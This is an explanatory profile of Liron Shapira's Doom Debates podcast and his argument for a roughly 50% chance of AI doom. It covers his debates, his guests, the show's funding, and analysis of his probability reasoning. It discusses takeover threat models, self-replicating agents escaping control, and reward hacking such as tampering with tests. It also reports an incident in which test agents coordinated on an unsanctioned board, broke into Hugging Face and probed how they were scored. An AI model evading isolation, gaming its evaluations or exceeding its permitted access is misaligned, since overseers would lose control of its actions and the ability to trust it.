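# Liron Shapira's Doom Debates and his case for a high probability of AI doom

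## Who is Liron Shapira, and what is Doom Debates?

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur and angel investor who hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast about whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. He started it in mid-2024. He puts the chance of doom at about 50% over the next twenty years or so, and in a typical episode he asks a guest why their estimate is lower, then tries to raise it. His case comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of superhuman AI long before modern chatbots existed. Both men are rationalists, members of a community around the website LessWrong that tries to reason more accurately, usually with explicit probabilities.

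Shapira studied computer science and runs Relationship Hero, a dating and relationship coaching startup. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a February talk to video makers who cover AI safety, Shapira (2026) said he had spent thousands of hours reading Yudkowsky and had known him for twenty years. He does not claim to be a researcher. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, the podcaster Theo Jaffee asked him in December 2023 where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Shapira could name only marginal points, such as whether dogs are conscious, and called his own grasp of the subject undergraduate-level by comparison.

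By then he was arguing about AI on Twitter most days. In one widely shared post, he pointed out that Paul Christiano, a former safety lead at OpenAI, gave doom a 50% chance. He led chants at protests for PauseAI, a group that wants a treaty to halt AI development, and spoke for the pessimists on the television show *Dr. Phil*. In September 2023 he debated a pseudonymous poster called Beff Jezos and other effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want people to build technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Shapira later released the recording on his own show. He also debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker and the founder of a self-driving car company, a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did. Some viewers told Shapira that he had done better than Yudkowsky, and he took this as a sign that he might have a talent for debating.

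### The ideas behind the show

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction do not share one canonical argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are critics of this view, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this leaves them without a definite argument to answer, and they settle on Yudkowsky as the community's central figure. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give an AI far smarter than people the goals its makers intend, and that with almost any other goals it would destroy humanity while pursuing them. Because nobody would survive such a failure to try again, he wants an enforced international treaty that bans building such a system.

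A few terms come up in nearly every episode. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. A single AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans at achieving almost any goal. Chess programs already have that kind of lead in chess, and a superintelligence would also have it in science, business and war.

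Foom is a very fast rise in AI capability as AI improves itself. An AI that is good enough at AI research could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same in less time. A few rounds of this might take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over foom in 2008, and Shapira debated it with Hanson in July 2024 in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. Hanson still thought the chance of doom was below 1%.

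Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. This is hard because developers train an AI on a measurable stand-in for what they want. If they reward a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, the assistant may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code.

The case that a badly aligned superintelligence would be deadly, rather than just useless or odd, rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant mind could want nothing except more paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe. In May 2026 an accelerationist who posts as Lumpenspace came on the show to dispute it, and according to Shapira's chapter list for the episode in *Doom Debates!*, he argued that paperclips won't happen because "it's boring". Instrumental convergence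 is the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, resources and survival as means to those goals. An AI that wants to cure cancer and an AI that wants paperclips can both use more money and computers, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off. So a pessimist who accepts both claims does not need to predict what a superintelligence will want, because nearly any goal would give it a motive to take control.

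P(Doom) is a person's subjective probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. It reflects the speaker's confidence, like a bettor's odds, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Speakers define the term differently, and their estimates can depend heavily on the date, as well as on what conditions they assume. Justin Helps, who makes the science channel Primer, told Shapira in April 2026 that his P(Doom) was 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040. One of the video makers at the February talk said 80% if someone builds superintelligence, but gave a lower overall estimate because people might prevent it from being built.

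Critics say that such numbers are made up. Shapira replied to Jaffee that anyone who has to make a decision under uncertainty needs some number, however rough. Jaffee then suggested that intuitions about doom may run too high, since people have feared nuclear war for eighty years and it has not happened. Shapira answered that if the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years is 0.99^80, or about 45%. His calculation is right, but it doesn't help either side much. Eighty years without a catastrophe favour "no risk at all" over "1% a year" by only a little more than two to one, so evidence of this sort will rarely settle an argument about P(Doom).

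### Why he started it

Shapira says "hate-listening" to podcasts finally pushed him to start the show. He would hear prominent people, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dismiss the risk while the host nodded along, and he had no platform to respond. He first planned to have his Twitter arguments on video, with whoever turned up. After debating Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin, and Keith Duggar, a co-host of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, he decided that well-known opponents argued no better than he did.

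Shapira now wants Doom Debates to be an institution where the people who build and promote AI feel they have to appear and defend themselves. In February 2026 his list of wanted guests included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as well as Andreessen and the psychologist Steven Pinker. He had publicly invited Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and heard nothing from either. About one in ten of his invitations succeeded. To make the invitations harder to ignore, he and his producer post pictures that look like trading cards, with the person's photograph and the word "Invited", and ask followers to like them. Shapira reckoned the show was at about one percent of where it needed to be.

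Shapira's other aim is for everyone to be "expected to have a thoughtful position on AI extinction risk", ideally one that does not put the risk below 1%, as he writes on the show's funding page, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira, 2026). Hanson's position would not meet that last condition. Doom Debates promotes one side of the argument, and Shapira is usually both moderator and debater. He is open about this. He told the video makers that he knew of no accessible show, apart from his fellow campaigner John Sherman's channel, that openly presents doom as likely, and he urged them to do the same.

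It is less clear how a better-informed audience would make anyone safer. When one of the video makers asked what viewers should do, Shapira suggested writing to Congress, joining protests and sharing the show, but admitted that he did not know which action would matter most. He thinks policy is the most effective way to bring about change, and hopes politicians will take notice of the show once it is popular enough. So far his evidence of progress consists of guests, endorsements and audience numbers. These show that some prominent people take the programme seriously, but not that it has changed policy or opinion outside its own audience.

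### Episodes and guests

Most episodes mix debate and interview. With a guest who broadly agrees with him, Shapira aims for about four parts interview to one part debate. With an opponent, he often goes through the argument for doom step by step to find where the guest gets off the "Doom Train", his name for the list of possible objections. That format takes little preparation, but he prepares heavily for some other guests. Before the economist Noah Smith came on, he worked through thousands of words of Smith's blog posts so that he could quote them to him.

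Guests have included the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Daniel Holz, who chairs the organisation behind the Doomsday Clock. Not all guests are sceptics. Emad Mostaque, who used to run the image-generation company Stability AI, gave a P(Doom) of 50%, the same as Shapira's. Some disputes are about issues other than probabilities. In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's property, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's writing amounted to violent rhetoric. Shapira condemned the attack and rejected the charge.

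Shapira also responds to people who won't come on the show. In February 2026, he went through Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on *Doom Debates* with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such episodes let the pessimists reply, but the absent person can't correct a misreading, so the episodes are weak evidence of what that person thinks.

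The show also includes street interviews and monthly live episodes in which viewers can call in and argue. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) debated audience members one at a time on 6 June at LessOnline, a rationalist conference in Berkeley, while the rest of the audience voted on when to bring up the next challenger. He occasionally hosts debates between two other people, such as the physicist Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI policy. By early June 2026 the directory Play Podcasts listed 167 episodes of Shapira's *Doom Debates!*, about 230 hours in all.

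### The $10,000 debate

The best-known debate that Shapira has moderated did not appear on Doom Debates. In spring 2026 an anonymous Twitter user, known for short as 47F, began offering money to anyone who would debate him. Shapira volunteered when the offer was $5,000, but 47F got Yudkowsky instead, for $10,000, and both sides accepted Shapira as host. In a livestream on 1 May, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) said that the money was already in escrow and that the debate would be recorded the following Monday. He specified that it would go on his personal YouTube channel, which he has had for about twenty years and which, he said, "has nothing to do with the word doom".

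As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky did not need the money but agreed because he wanted strangers to have a way to prove they were serious about debating him, and he thought $10,000 was a reasonable threshold. The fee was a poor test of good faith. 47F, whom the show's notes call an "AI director", had predicted before the recording that Shapira would refuse to publish it, but Shapira published it. *Please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that same month, describes the debate as a mess in which the challenger interrupted, yelled and swore. It mainly criticizes Yudkowsky for lending his reputation to such an event and for wearing a steampunk costume to it, and it pleads with him to stop making public appearances altogether.

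The post also calls the event a Doom Debates podcast. It was on a different channel, but the mistake is understandable because Shapira hosted the debate and promoted it on Doom Debates livestreams. On 8 May, he and his producer discussed the reaction in another livestream, which had a chapter called "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment" and another reporting that Yudkowsky wanted a second round.

### Audience and money

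The audience is small for a show with such aims. In the August 2026 version of the funding page, Shapira reports over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month. He estimates that the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular interview show that often covers AI, is about 25 times larger. In February he had reported about 2,000 viewing hours per video at one or two videos a week, or very roughly 9,000 to 17,000 hours a month, so the audience had probably grown. The February transcript also mentions 150,000 YouTube subscribers, which may be a slip because it is hard to reconcile with the viewing hours or with advertising income of $400 a month. Shapira also said in February that 96% of viewers were men.

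Shapira made the show alone for the first year. Then a viewer donated one bitcoin, and Shapira hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and had a studio built. Production now costs about $150,000 a year, of which $120,000 is Nagel's salary and the rest pays for interns and other outside help. Shapira took no income from the show in 2024 or 2025 and has promised to take none in 2026 or 2027.

Viewers pay for nearly all of this, and a few of them pay for most of it. Of the roughly $200,000 they had given by August, one person gave $150,000, two others gave $35,000 between them, and another 67 gave smaller amounts. Shapira was then seeking a further $50,000 to fund the show through the end of the year. In a 3 September update on the fundraising site Manifund, Shapira (2026) reported that a single donor, Daniel Brockman, had since given that amount. He also reported $4,700 a year from Substack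 subscriptions, which he had previously overlooked. With about $5,000 from YouTube advertising, the show's regular income comes to less than a tenth of its costs.

Shapira hopes to increase the show's audience 10 to 100 times within three years because he expects mainstream interest in human extinction from AI to rise sharply soon. If the money runs out first, he says he will continue alone, with fewer and rougher episodes and less prominent guests.

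## Why does he put the chance of doom at about 50%?

In June 2026 Peter Clarke, host of the podcast Team Futurism, asked Shapira what his number meant. Shapira answered in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* that he gives a 50% chance that by 2050 humanity will have permanently lost more than 99% of its future's potential value. He put the chance at about 40% by the early 2030s. He also gave a 10% chance of a foom within the next year or two, which he treats as doom.

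He then suggested a cleaner definition, under which doom means that the future holds less value than the present. By his estimate, a simple extrapolation of economic growth would make the future a quadrillion times more valuable than the present. A future that lost 99.9% of that value would still be a trillion times better than today, so it would count as doom under the first definition but not the second. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins, who debated Shapira at the Manifest conference, reports another version of Shapira's estimate, a roughly 50% chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes.

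The figures also don't fit a steady risk. A 10% chance of doom every year for 24 years compounds to 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92%. If the 10% covers two years instead of one, the total is still about 72%. The risk has to average about 8% a year to reach 40% in about six years, then fall to about 1% a year to reach 50% by 2050.

Such a drop makes sense if someone builds superintelligence by the early 2030s and the outcome becomes clear quickly, but less sense if superintelligence, and therefore the danger, comes late. The numbers could also fit together if some fooms end well. Shapira was speaking off the cuff, and he probably didn't derive any of these figures from the others.

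Shapira says 50% partly in reaction to other people's numbers. He told Clarke that he would happily move "plus or minus tens of percents", and that any double-digit estimate is fine, including the 12% he remembers Vitalik Buterin giving. He can't accept 3%, or the 0.01% he attributes to Dean Ball, and he uses 50% to express how overconfident he thinks such low estimates are.

That is a reason to reject 0.01%, but it would apply equally well if his own estimate were 12% or 85%. A person who is very unsure can still sensibly offer even odds, so 50% may be a real estimate, though a coarse one. The figure has hardly moved since July 2024, when Shapira put it "on the order of 50%" in a debate with Hanson. He defends with more conviction the claim that the risk is at least 10% or so.

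### Superintelligence soon

At LessOnline in June, Shapira (2026) broke his case into three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first superintelligences, and even aligned ones would end in a lethal balance of power. By "godlike" he meant something that would surprise us as much as the civilisation of 2046 would surprise someone from the year zero. By "soon" he meant within about ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon.

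Shapira means the ability to steer outcomes, which he describes in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* as starting from a result and working backwards to the actions that would produce it. Outside games such as chess, people still do this better than anything else, and he thinks this is why we keep tigers in zoos. But he sees no reason why the human brain, three pounds of tissue running on 20 watts, should be the best possible device for this.

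The first challenger at LessOnline, Igor, pointed out that each step up in AI capability has taken exponentially more electricity, so a godlike AI might need more power than the Earth has available. Shapira answered that the brain runs on 20 watts, which proves that intelligence can run on little power, and that engineers can beat biology on efficiency, as solar panels beat leaves at capturing sunlight. This shows that physics allows such an efficient AI, but not when anyone will build one. When Igor asked him about timing, Igor's own guess was not before 2032, and Shapira readily counted that as soon.

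Igor also compared intelligence to the smoothness of a polished ball. If people are already nearly smooth, there may be little left to gain. Shapira did not dispute this, but when the journalist Berlinski raised a similar possibility, he said the machines would still be fast. Another challenger doubted that anyone could build data centres quickly enough for godlike AI within ten years, and noted that a superhuman programmer need not be good at physical science. He was less doubtful about twenty years, because AI might improve itself by then. Shapira said he had no special insight into dates and relied on the people who forecast them.

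Shapira cites the forecast AI 2027, which he called "as good a guess as any" when he spoke to Clarke, though its authors keep adjusting their dates by a few years. At LessOnline he said that they, like him, leave some probability for the late 2030s. The challenger pointed out that AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman programmer, not a godlike AI. Getting from one to the other depends on how quickly such programmers could improve AI itself. Shapira didn't try to settle that, and said only that a few years either way weren't worth arguing about.

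In Shapira's argument, the date also affects whether anyone can learn to control a superintelligence. He told Berlinski's group that speed is "pretty load-bearing" because, with a century to prepare, researchers could experiment and work out a theory of control. He doesn't think they can do that in a few years.

### Why nobody would align the first ones

Developers write a program that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the AI's outputs score well, rather than writing the AI's goals into its code. They can check how the AI behaves, but they understand much less about its inner workings. At LessOnline, Shapira compared such an AI to a student who gets an A by spotting which answers are inconsistent and seeing others reflected in a mirror. The teacher sees a good grade and learns what the student is really like only after the tests stop.

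A challenger named Ishan thought this assumed a hidden wish to kill people, which training covers up. He said a new network is blank, with no inclination to kill or save anyone, so it should end up with whatever its developers train into it. In his view, if Claude, Anthropic's AI, lies about the quality of its code, it does so because its developers accidentally rewarded lying.

Shapira asked Ishan to imagine the universe five billion years ago, before (in his telling) there was any life. Nobody could have pointed to a living thing as evidence, yet once molecules began to copy themselves, life took over the Earth. He expects the same of AI, because even though many AIs may be friendly, one that copies itself and ignores commands would spread like a weed. He could also have answered that his argument doesn't require an AI that wants to kill. It requires only an AI whose goals differ from ours,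 plus instrumental convergence, and Ishan's own example shows how developers can instil the wrong goals by accident.

Ishan was right to ask for evidence. The comparison with early life makes it plausible that people would struggle to remove a capable, self-copying AI. But we can learn little from it about how likely such an AI is to appear, or whether anyone could stop it early, since early life had no opponents.

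The next challenger, Slava, expected future AI to look like a company, with many agents passing readable messages and weaker AIs monitoring them. Shapira agreed that an organisation built like this would be easy to inspect. But he feared that an agent might start replicating by accident, as some computer viruses have spread further than their authors intended. Such an agent would stop being transparent if transparency got in the way of replicating.

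Shapira also worries that an aligned AI might write a successor that lacks some of its safeguards, and that the successor might do the same. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream ten days after LessOnline, he described this as the main way people lose control. He can't picture humans still being in charge after so many rounds of copying and redesign. In May, a caller known as Williawa had made the good objection that a properly aligned superintelligence would understand the danger and refuse to build a successor with different goals. Shapira answered that he constantly has to stop and redirect today's coding agents, and that without those interruptions a single wrong decision could compound.

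### Why a superintelligence would not come to care

Clarke, who had also been one of the challengers at LessOnline, argued that creatures value life more as they become more intelligent. He said that children stamp on ants for fun but adults mostly don't, and that people leave valuable forests standing for the sake of spotted owls. He thought an AI would have more reason to care about us, since we created it. Shapira replied that we spare ants because they are rarely in our way. Once someone can use every cubic centimetre of space, he said, the ants are "squatters on prime real estate". He allowed that some AIs might set aside a habitat for humanity, but thought they would fall behind AIs that didn't.

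Shapira bases this on a general theory he calls intelladynamics, by analogy with thermodynamics. Physicists can reason about engines without knowing how a particular one is built, and Shapira thinks we can reason the same way about anything that steers outcomes well. His version of the orthogonality thesis is that the ability to steer is separate from the destination. He compares this to a car, whose engine will drive it wherever the wheel points, and in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* he credits the comparison to a LessWrong post called "Steering Systems". He calls the powerful part of an AI a "goal engine". He has also used "goal-completeness" to mean the ability to take any goal as input and work towards it, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program.

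To show what follows from this, he asked Clarke to imagine an AI whose only aim is to reproduce. It would have no reason to trade with people, because it could build better things than they could sell it. It might study a few of them, but that wouldn't take long, and it would find no reason to start valuing them as it planned.

Prakash Narayanan, a co-host of the June livestream, disputed the point about trade. He said a subsistence farmer in Uganda already has almost no control over the world economy, and buyers in America can already get Ugandan cotton by pressing a button on Amazon, so he asked why it would matter to the farmer if the buyer were an AI. Shapira answered that Americans trade for the cotton because seizing the land isn't worth the trouble and because they think it would be wrong. A superintelligence might have neither reason. People decide where cows live without trading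 with them. And an AI that turned the Earth into a factory for space probes might run it hot enough to boil the oceans, which would kill the farmer whether or not the AI wanted his land.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence brings kindness. But the reproducing machine starts out with no regard for people, and Ishan was disputing whether real AIs will start out that way. Shapira is also less sure than he sounded with Clarke. In March, in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, he wondered whether any mind would notice that pain and pleasure are special, and so might come to care about suffering. He added that this would also raise the chance of an AI that maximises pain.

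### Several aligned superintelligences

For the third claim, Shapira asked the LessOnline audience to suppose that he was wrong about alignment and that every AI obeys its owner. Many people would then have a powerful AI that does what they ask. He expected the result to resemble an unstable nuclear arms race in which fifty countries or companies have an unknown number of weapons and one is about to finish a missile shield, so the others must attack now or lose the ability to. The first challenger thought that large, relatively stable powers would stay ahead of terrorists, and that rogue AIs would cause mass death without killing everyone. Shapira conceded that there were two ways to avoid such a war, though he expected neither. A singleton, a single AI strong enough to stop all rivals, could keep the peace if it were aligned, or several AIs could be clever enough to foresee a ruinous war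 and negotiate.

William then argued from Shapira's own beliefs. If foom is fast, he said, the first lab to build an aligned superintelligence has a month or more before anyone else catches up. That AI would see the arms race coming, would not want it, and could prevent it. Shapira agreed that things look good if an aligned AI fooms, but said his claim assumed several centres of power. Marius objected that someone arguing for doom has to show that there will be many powers, not just assume it. Pressed on whether one lab would pull away, Shapira said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way," but he suggested that others might sabotage a lab that had begun to foom.

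William and Marius had the stronger argument. A fast foom makes an arms race unlikely, and a slow one gives people more time to learn and react. The third claim can still be true in some futures, but it can't add much to the probability of doom for someone who thinks foom will probably be fast. About two weeks later, Shapira told Clarke that he had been "somewhat convinced" that the first superintelligences might set up a peaceful world government. He said most of his probability of disaster now comes from the first ones not caring what humanity wants.

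He also objects to the singleton because one company would rule the world, a point he raised with Williawa in May. That could well be a catastrophe, and it might count as doom under his first definition, but it isn't extinction.

Shapira calls his reasons for doom "disjoint", meaning that any one of them could be enough, so he doesn't accept the common criticism that doom requires many steps to all hold. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence by 2050 is 90% likely, that the first ones have a 70% chance of being misaligned, and that aligned ones still have a 30% chance of destroying us. The chance of doom is then 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 71%. Someone as confident as Shapira sounds that alignment will fail ought to put the chance of doom above 50%.

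The difference is presumably his allowance for being wrong. He describes two main hopes, though he doesn't think either is likely. One is that agents will work much faster than people without being vastly more intelligent. The other is that the next big advance will take thirty years and today's friendlier AIs will help researchers prepare for it.

### The Icarus curve

Shapira readily admits that today's AI doesn't look much like any of this. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for his day job and says it has made him 700% faster. He told Clarke that current models are helpful 99.99% of the time and "don't seem to be rebelling".

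He reconciles this with doom through what he calls the Icarus curve. On this view, each new model makes life better until AI can steer outcomes from start to finish better than people can. Then people lose control and everything abruptly gets worse. Nobody can predict this by extending the trend, because the trend is good right up to the break. He expects the break to come with a new kind of AI, which he discussed on the show with the researcher Steven Byrnes. It would learn less from imitating text and more from trial and error in pursuit of a score, and he says such systems tend to cheat.

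In the March livestream, a caller, EJJ, asked why an AI would pursue world domination when most goals have easier solutions. A robot sent out for coffee could take over the world and ban cars so that it doesn't get run over, or it could wear a construction worker's vest. Shapira largely agreed, and conceded that coding agents had turned out better than he had feared. But he thinks a single AI that keeps going would be enough to cause doom. A nuclear explosion stops when its fuel runs out, and he sees nothing comparable that would stop a runaway AI.

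He also admitted that he would have expected agents this capable to run wild. He said that every day they don't is a "penny" of evidence against his view, and that he had also updated only slightly toward Quintin Pope's case that alignment is tractable. He thinks Claude doesn't run wild mostly because it can't yet. He would change his mind more if a future Claude could build a company from scratch better than he can and still nobody had died.

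That is a real test, but it comes late, and until then his theory predicts the same good conditions as the optimists' theories. Barnett and colleagues complain about this kind of thing. The good years since 2023 should still count as some evidence against doom, and he partly accepts this. In the June livestream he said he would have favoured a pause three years earlier, and that by carrying on, "we kind of gambled and won".

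In July 2026, a few weeks after Shapira told Clarke that models weren't rebelling, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated. Its August report, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The journalist Mathew Ingram quotes one of their messages: "Wow huge distributed agent swarm". Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, according to Platformer's summary of an account by METR's Ajeya Cotra.

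The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is much closer to Shapira's cheating student than to a rebellion. Marcus cautions in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had switched off safeguards it would normally run, so he treats the episode as something like an upper bound on how bad things could be. Still, it weakens Slava's hope of supervising teams of agents through their messages, because the attack happened even though these messages were plain enough for a journalist to quote. It also supports Shapira's case less than he might want, because hundreds of agents got past their limits at once without setting off the runaway growth he fears from a single one. He can answer, as he did about Claude in March, that they weren't yet capable of it.

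## How does he debate, and what do his guests object to?

Shapira opens most interviews with a jingle, "What's your P(Doom)?", and expects a number. He calls anything from 10% to 90% the "sane zone". In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he told the student Liam Robins in mid-2025 that he strongly suspects anyone who says 4% of being dumb.

In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, early in 2026, Shapira asked Steven Bonnell, the political streamer known as Destiny, for his P(doom). Bonnell began at less than 1% for human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years. He then granted that AI could far surpass human intelligence, could find a way to wipe people out and might not share their morality. Shapira asked why, then, he wouldn't even go to 1%. Bonnell said he was just "vibing it", because he hadn't yet seen anything that looked like a threat to humanity. When Shapira asked one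 last time, Bonnell said 5% over the next twenty years. Shapira was delighted, and told him that 2%, or odds of 49 to 1 against, would have been "an insane bet".

But Bonnell's estimates implied about 2%. He gave a 15–25% chance of a serious AI incident in the next five to ten years, and a 90% chance that people would then get AI under control. That leaves 1.5–2.5%, plus whatever he would add for a disaster that came without warning. He offered no argument for 5%, and said afterwards that his view was conceptually much the same.

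Asking for a number stops a guest from accepting every premise and then dismissing the conclusion. It is less clear why 5% is sane and 2% isn't, since people are often justifiably 98% sure of things. Shapira also wavers on what a low number implies. He told Bonnell that at 5%, gambling on AI for its benefits starts to make sense. About two months later, he told the economist Noah Smith that 5% was "barely close enough" to 50% for the two of them to want similar policies.

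In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the engineer John Alioto asked Shapira in turn how anyone derives a 50% probability of doom. Shapira asked to keep to the subject of the debate, and Alioto complained that he never got a derivation.

### The Doom Train

Shapira uses the Doom Train to find out where a low number comes from. The 2025 version has eleven stops, each a claim that contradicts the case for doom. After debating him at Manifest that June, Robins gave each claim a probability. By the time he came on the show, he had these:

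| Claim | Robins's probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20%, taken to mean that people could stop a misaligned AGI in time |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | Counted with claim 5 |
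| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment (aligning a superintelligence) is tractable | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | No effect, because confident optimism has the same fault |

Someone who rejects all eleven claims believes that a vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, that nobody will align or stop it, and that it will take everything and spare no one. Since that outcome is doom, anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of the claims. The inference works only if the list covers every way to avoid doom. Bonnell suggested another, in which a limited disaster frightens governments into acting, as he thinks Hiroshima did. Shapira replied that this was close to his own usual answer when people ask how humanity might survive.

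A guest can also think doom unlikely while believing that each of the claims is probably false. If there were eleven independent ways out, each with a 20% chance, the probability of doom would be 0.8^11, or about 9%. Shapira would object that the stops aren't independent. He warned Robins that multiplying them is "fraught with peril", and pessimists use the term "multiple stage fallacy" for reaching a tiny number by multiplying underestimated odds.

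Robins used a flowchart with several routes to doom, since an unaligned AI could kill everyone whether or not an aligned one would have kept the peace. It gave 38%. (Simply multiplying the chances of staying on at every stop would have given less than 6%.)

They argued longest on the show about claim 4, which Shapira put at 2%. Robins thought more than 95% of the smartest people are decent, so a superintelligence might be too. Shapira answered that people evolved morality because they do better by cooperating, and that a few psychopaths still thrive by exploiting everyone else's trust. An AI that doesn't need people, he said, would have even less reason to be good. Robins said he could go down to 15% or 20%, but wanted to hear from someone on the other side first.

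Shapira was happy with 38%, but Robins didn't believe it and multiplied it by three more numbers. He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) had put the risk at 0.12%, and 0.6 because AI developers and security officials didn't seem alarmed. The result was about 3%.

Shapira attacked all three. He said people's survival so far is no evidence either way, because they would have no past extinction to look back on whether or not doom was coming in 2027. He quoted a tweet saying that Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%, and he read out praise from former national security officials for Yudkowsky's book on AI extinction. Robins changed his numbers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which gave 8%.

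Most of that rise came from the superforecasters, where the new evidence was thinnest. Robins had said he would need to read the Samotsvety estimate first. Shapira added that he had heard many of the low forecasts came before ChatGPT, but the study Robins relied on ran in April and May 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release. A reader of Robins's work later made the better objection that the study had deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical about AI risk.

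Both men also made arithmetic errors. Robins called his three numbers Bayes factors, which measure how much better some evidence fits one hypothesis than its rival. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds, but Robins multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, his first set of numbers gives about 5% and his second about 12%, so his final estimate should have been inside the sane zone. Shapira said that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to over 90%, but the same change in odds would raise 50% to about 74%.

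A year later, Robins put his P(Doom) at 17.42%. His flowchart total had risen only to 42%. He had become more confident that AGI is coming and more doubtful that intelligence makes an AI good. But he had also raised his estimate of the chance of stopping a rogue AI to 30%, because recent incidents had put companies and governments on alert.

Most of the rise came from discounting that total less heavily. He dropped two of his three discounts, both of which Shapira had challenged on the show. Robins decided that failed prophecies by cranks say little about warnings from leading scientists, and that nobody is ever around to record an extinction. He called his earlier trust in calm insiders politically naive, and by then many of them had spoken up. He kept the superforecasters, whose median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, but cut their weight from 80% to 60%:

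0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old weight of 80%, the result would be about 9%, so it depends heavily on how much he defers to them. The result also isn't quite comparable with his first figure, which was for doom by 2040.

Shapira also uses the train to show that sceptics reject the argument for doom at different points. He told Robins that sceptics have no shared account of why we'll be fine, unlike the experts who explain why vaccines work. That is a reason to trust them less as a group. But having several separate ways to survive makes survival more likely, just as Shapira thinks several separate routes to doom make doom more likely.

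### Paraphrase, "cope" and analogy

Before he answers a guest, Shapira usually restates the guest's view and asks whether he has it right. He did this for much of his hour with Alioto, who repeatedly told him he had it wrong and at one point asked him to just state Shapira's own position. Shapira replied that he was "seventy percent done" understanding Alioto's. The method is slow and can sound like putting words in someone's mouth, but it eventually led him and Alioto to the exact wording they disagreed about.

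He has less patience with views he thinks people hold because they are comforting. When Robins said the idea that an unaligned superintelligence would spare us was "just cope", Shapira agreed at once. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a 2025 crossover with *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, he called the stops on the train "Hopium stops". He also discounts optimism among AI developers because they have millions of dollars at stake.

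That is a fair reason to give their opinions less weight, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. It also applies to his own side, since he admits that a "doom shop" attracts customers looking for doom. He has also withdrawn one such charge, telling Alioto that he used to think people who accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence were being disingenuous but had since decided they were sincere.

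Shapira calls his style "camping", after players of shooting games who stay in one spot and pick off whoever comes past. He and the hosts, Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, all learned to argue in online fights over atheism. Zuber pointed out that camping isn't a good way to find out you are wrong, but Shapira thought the world needs some campers anyway. Brodski admitted to "train fatigue" and suggested keeping to a guest's one or two biggest stops, which Shapira said was a good point.

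Shapira tends to use sweeping analogies. At LessOnline he used the origin of life, and with Robins he compared AI to a computer virus to answer people who expect an off button. A virus has an off button only if its author included one, and even then it may break. This is a good reply to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, whom Shapira remembers saying he could just shoot the AI. But a virus is tiny and runs anywhere, while today's best models need data centres, which Bonnell said would be easy to spot from their power lines and heat. Shapira replied that a 2026 MacBook will eventually be enough to run a superintelligence, because the brain uses so little power, and his virus comparison depends on that prediction about hardware.

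Prime numbers came up with Brodski and Zuber. Euclid proved that the primes go on forever, though it might seem that nobody could ever know this. If you multiply any finite list of primes together and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Shapira took a second lesson from the proof, that we are "allowed to know" such things at all. Darwin showed that we can also know where our emotions come from, and Shapira thinks language models have now done the same for meaning, by representing a concept such as love as a long list of coordinates.

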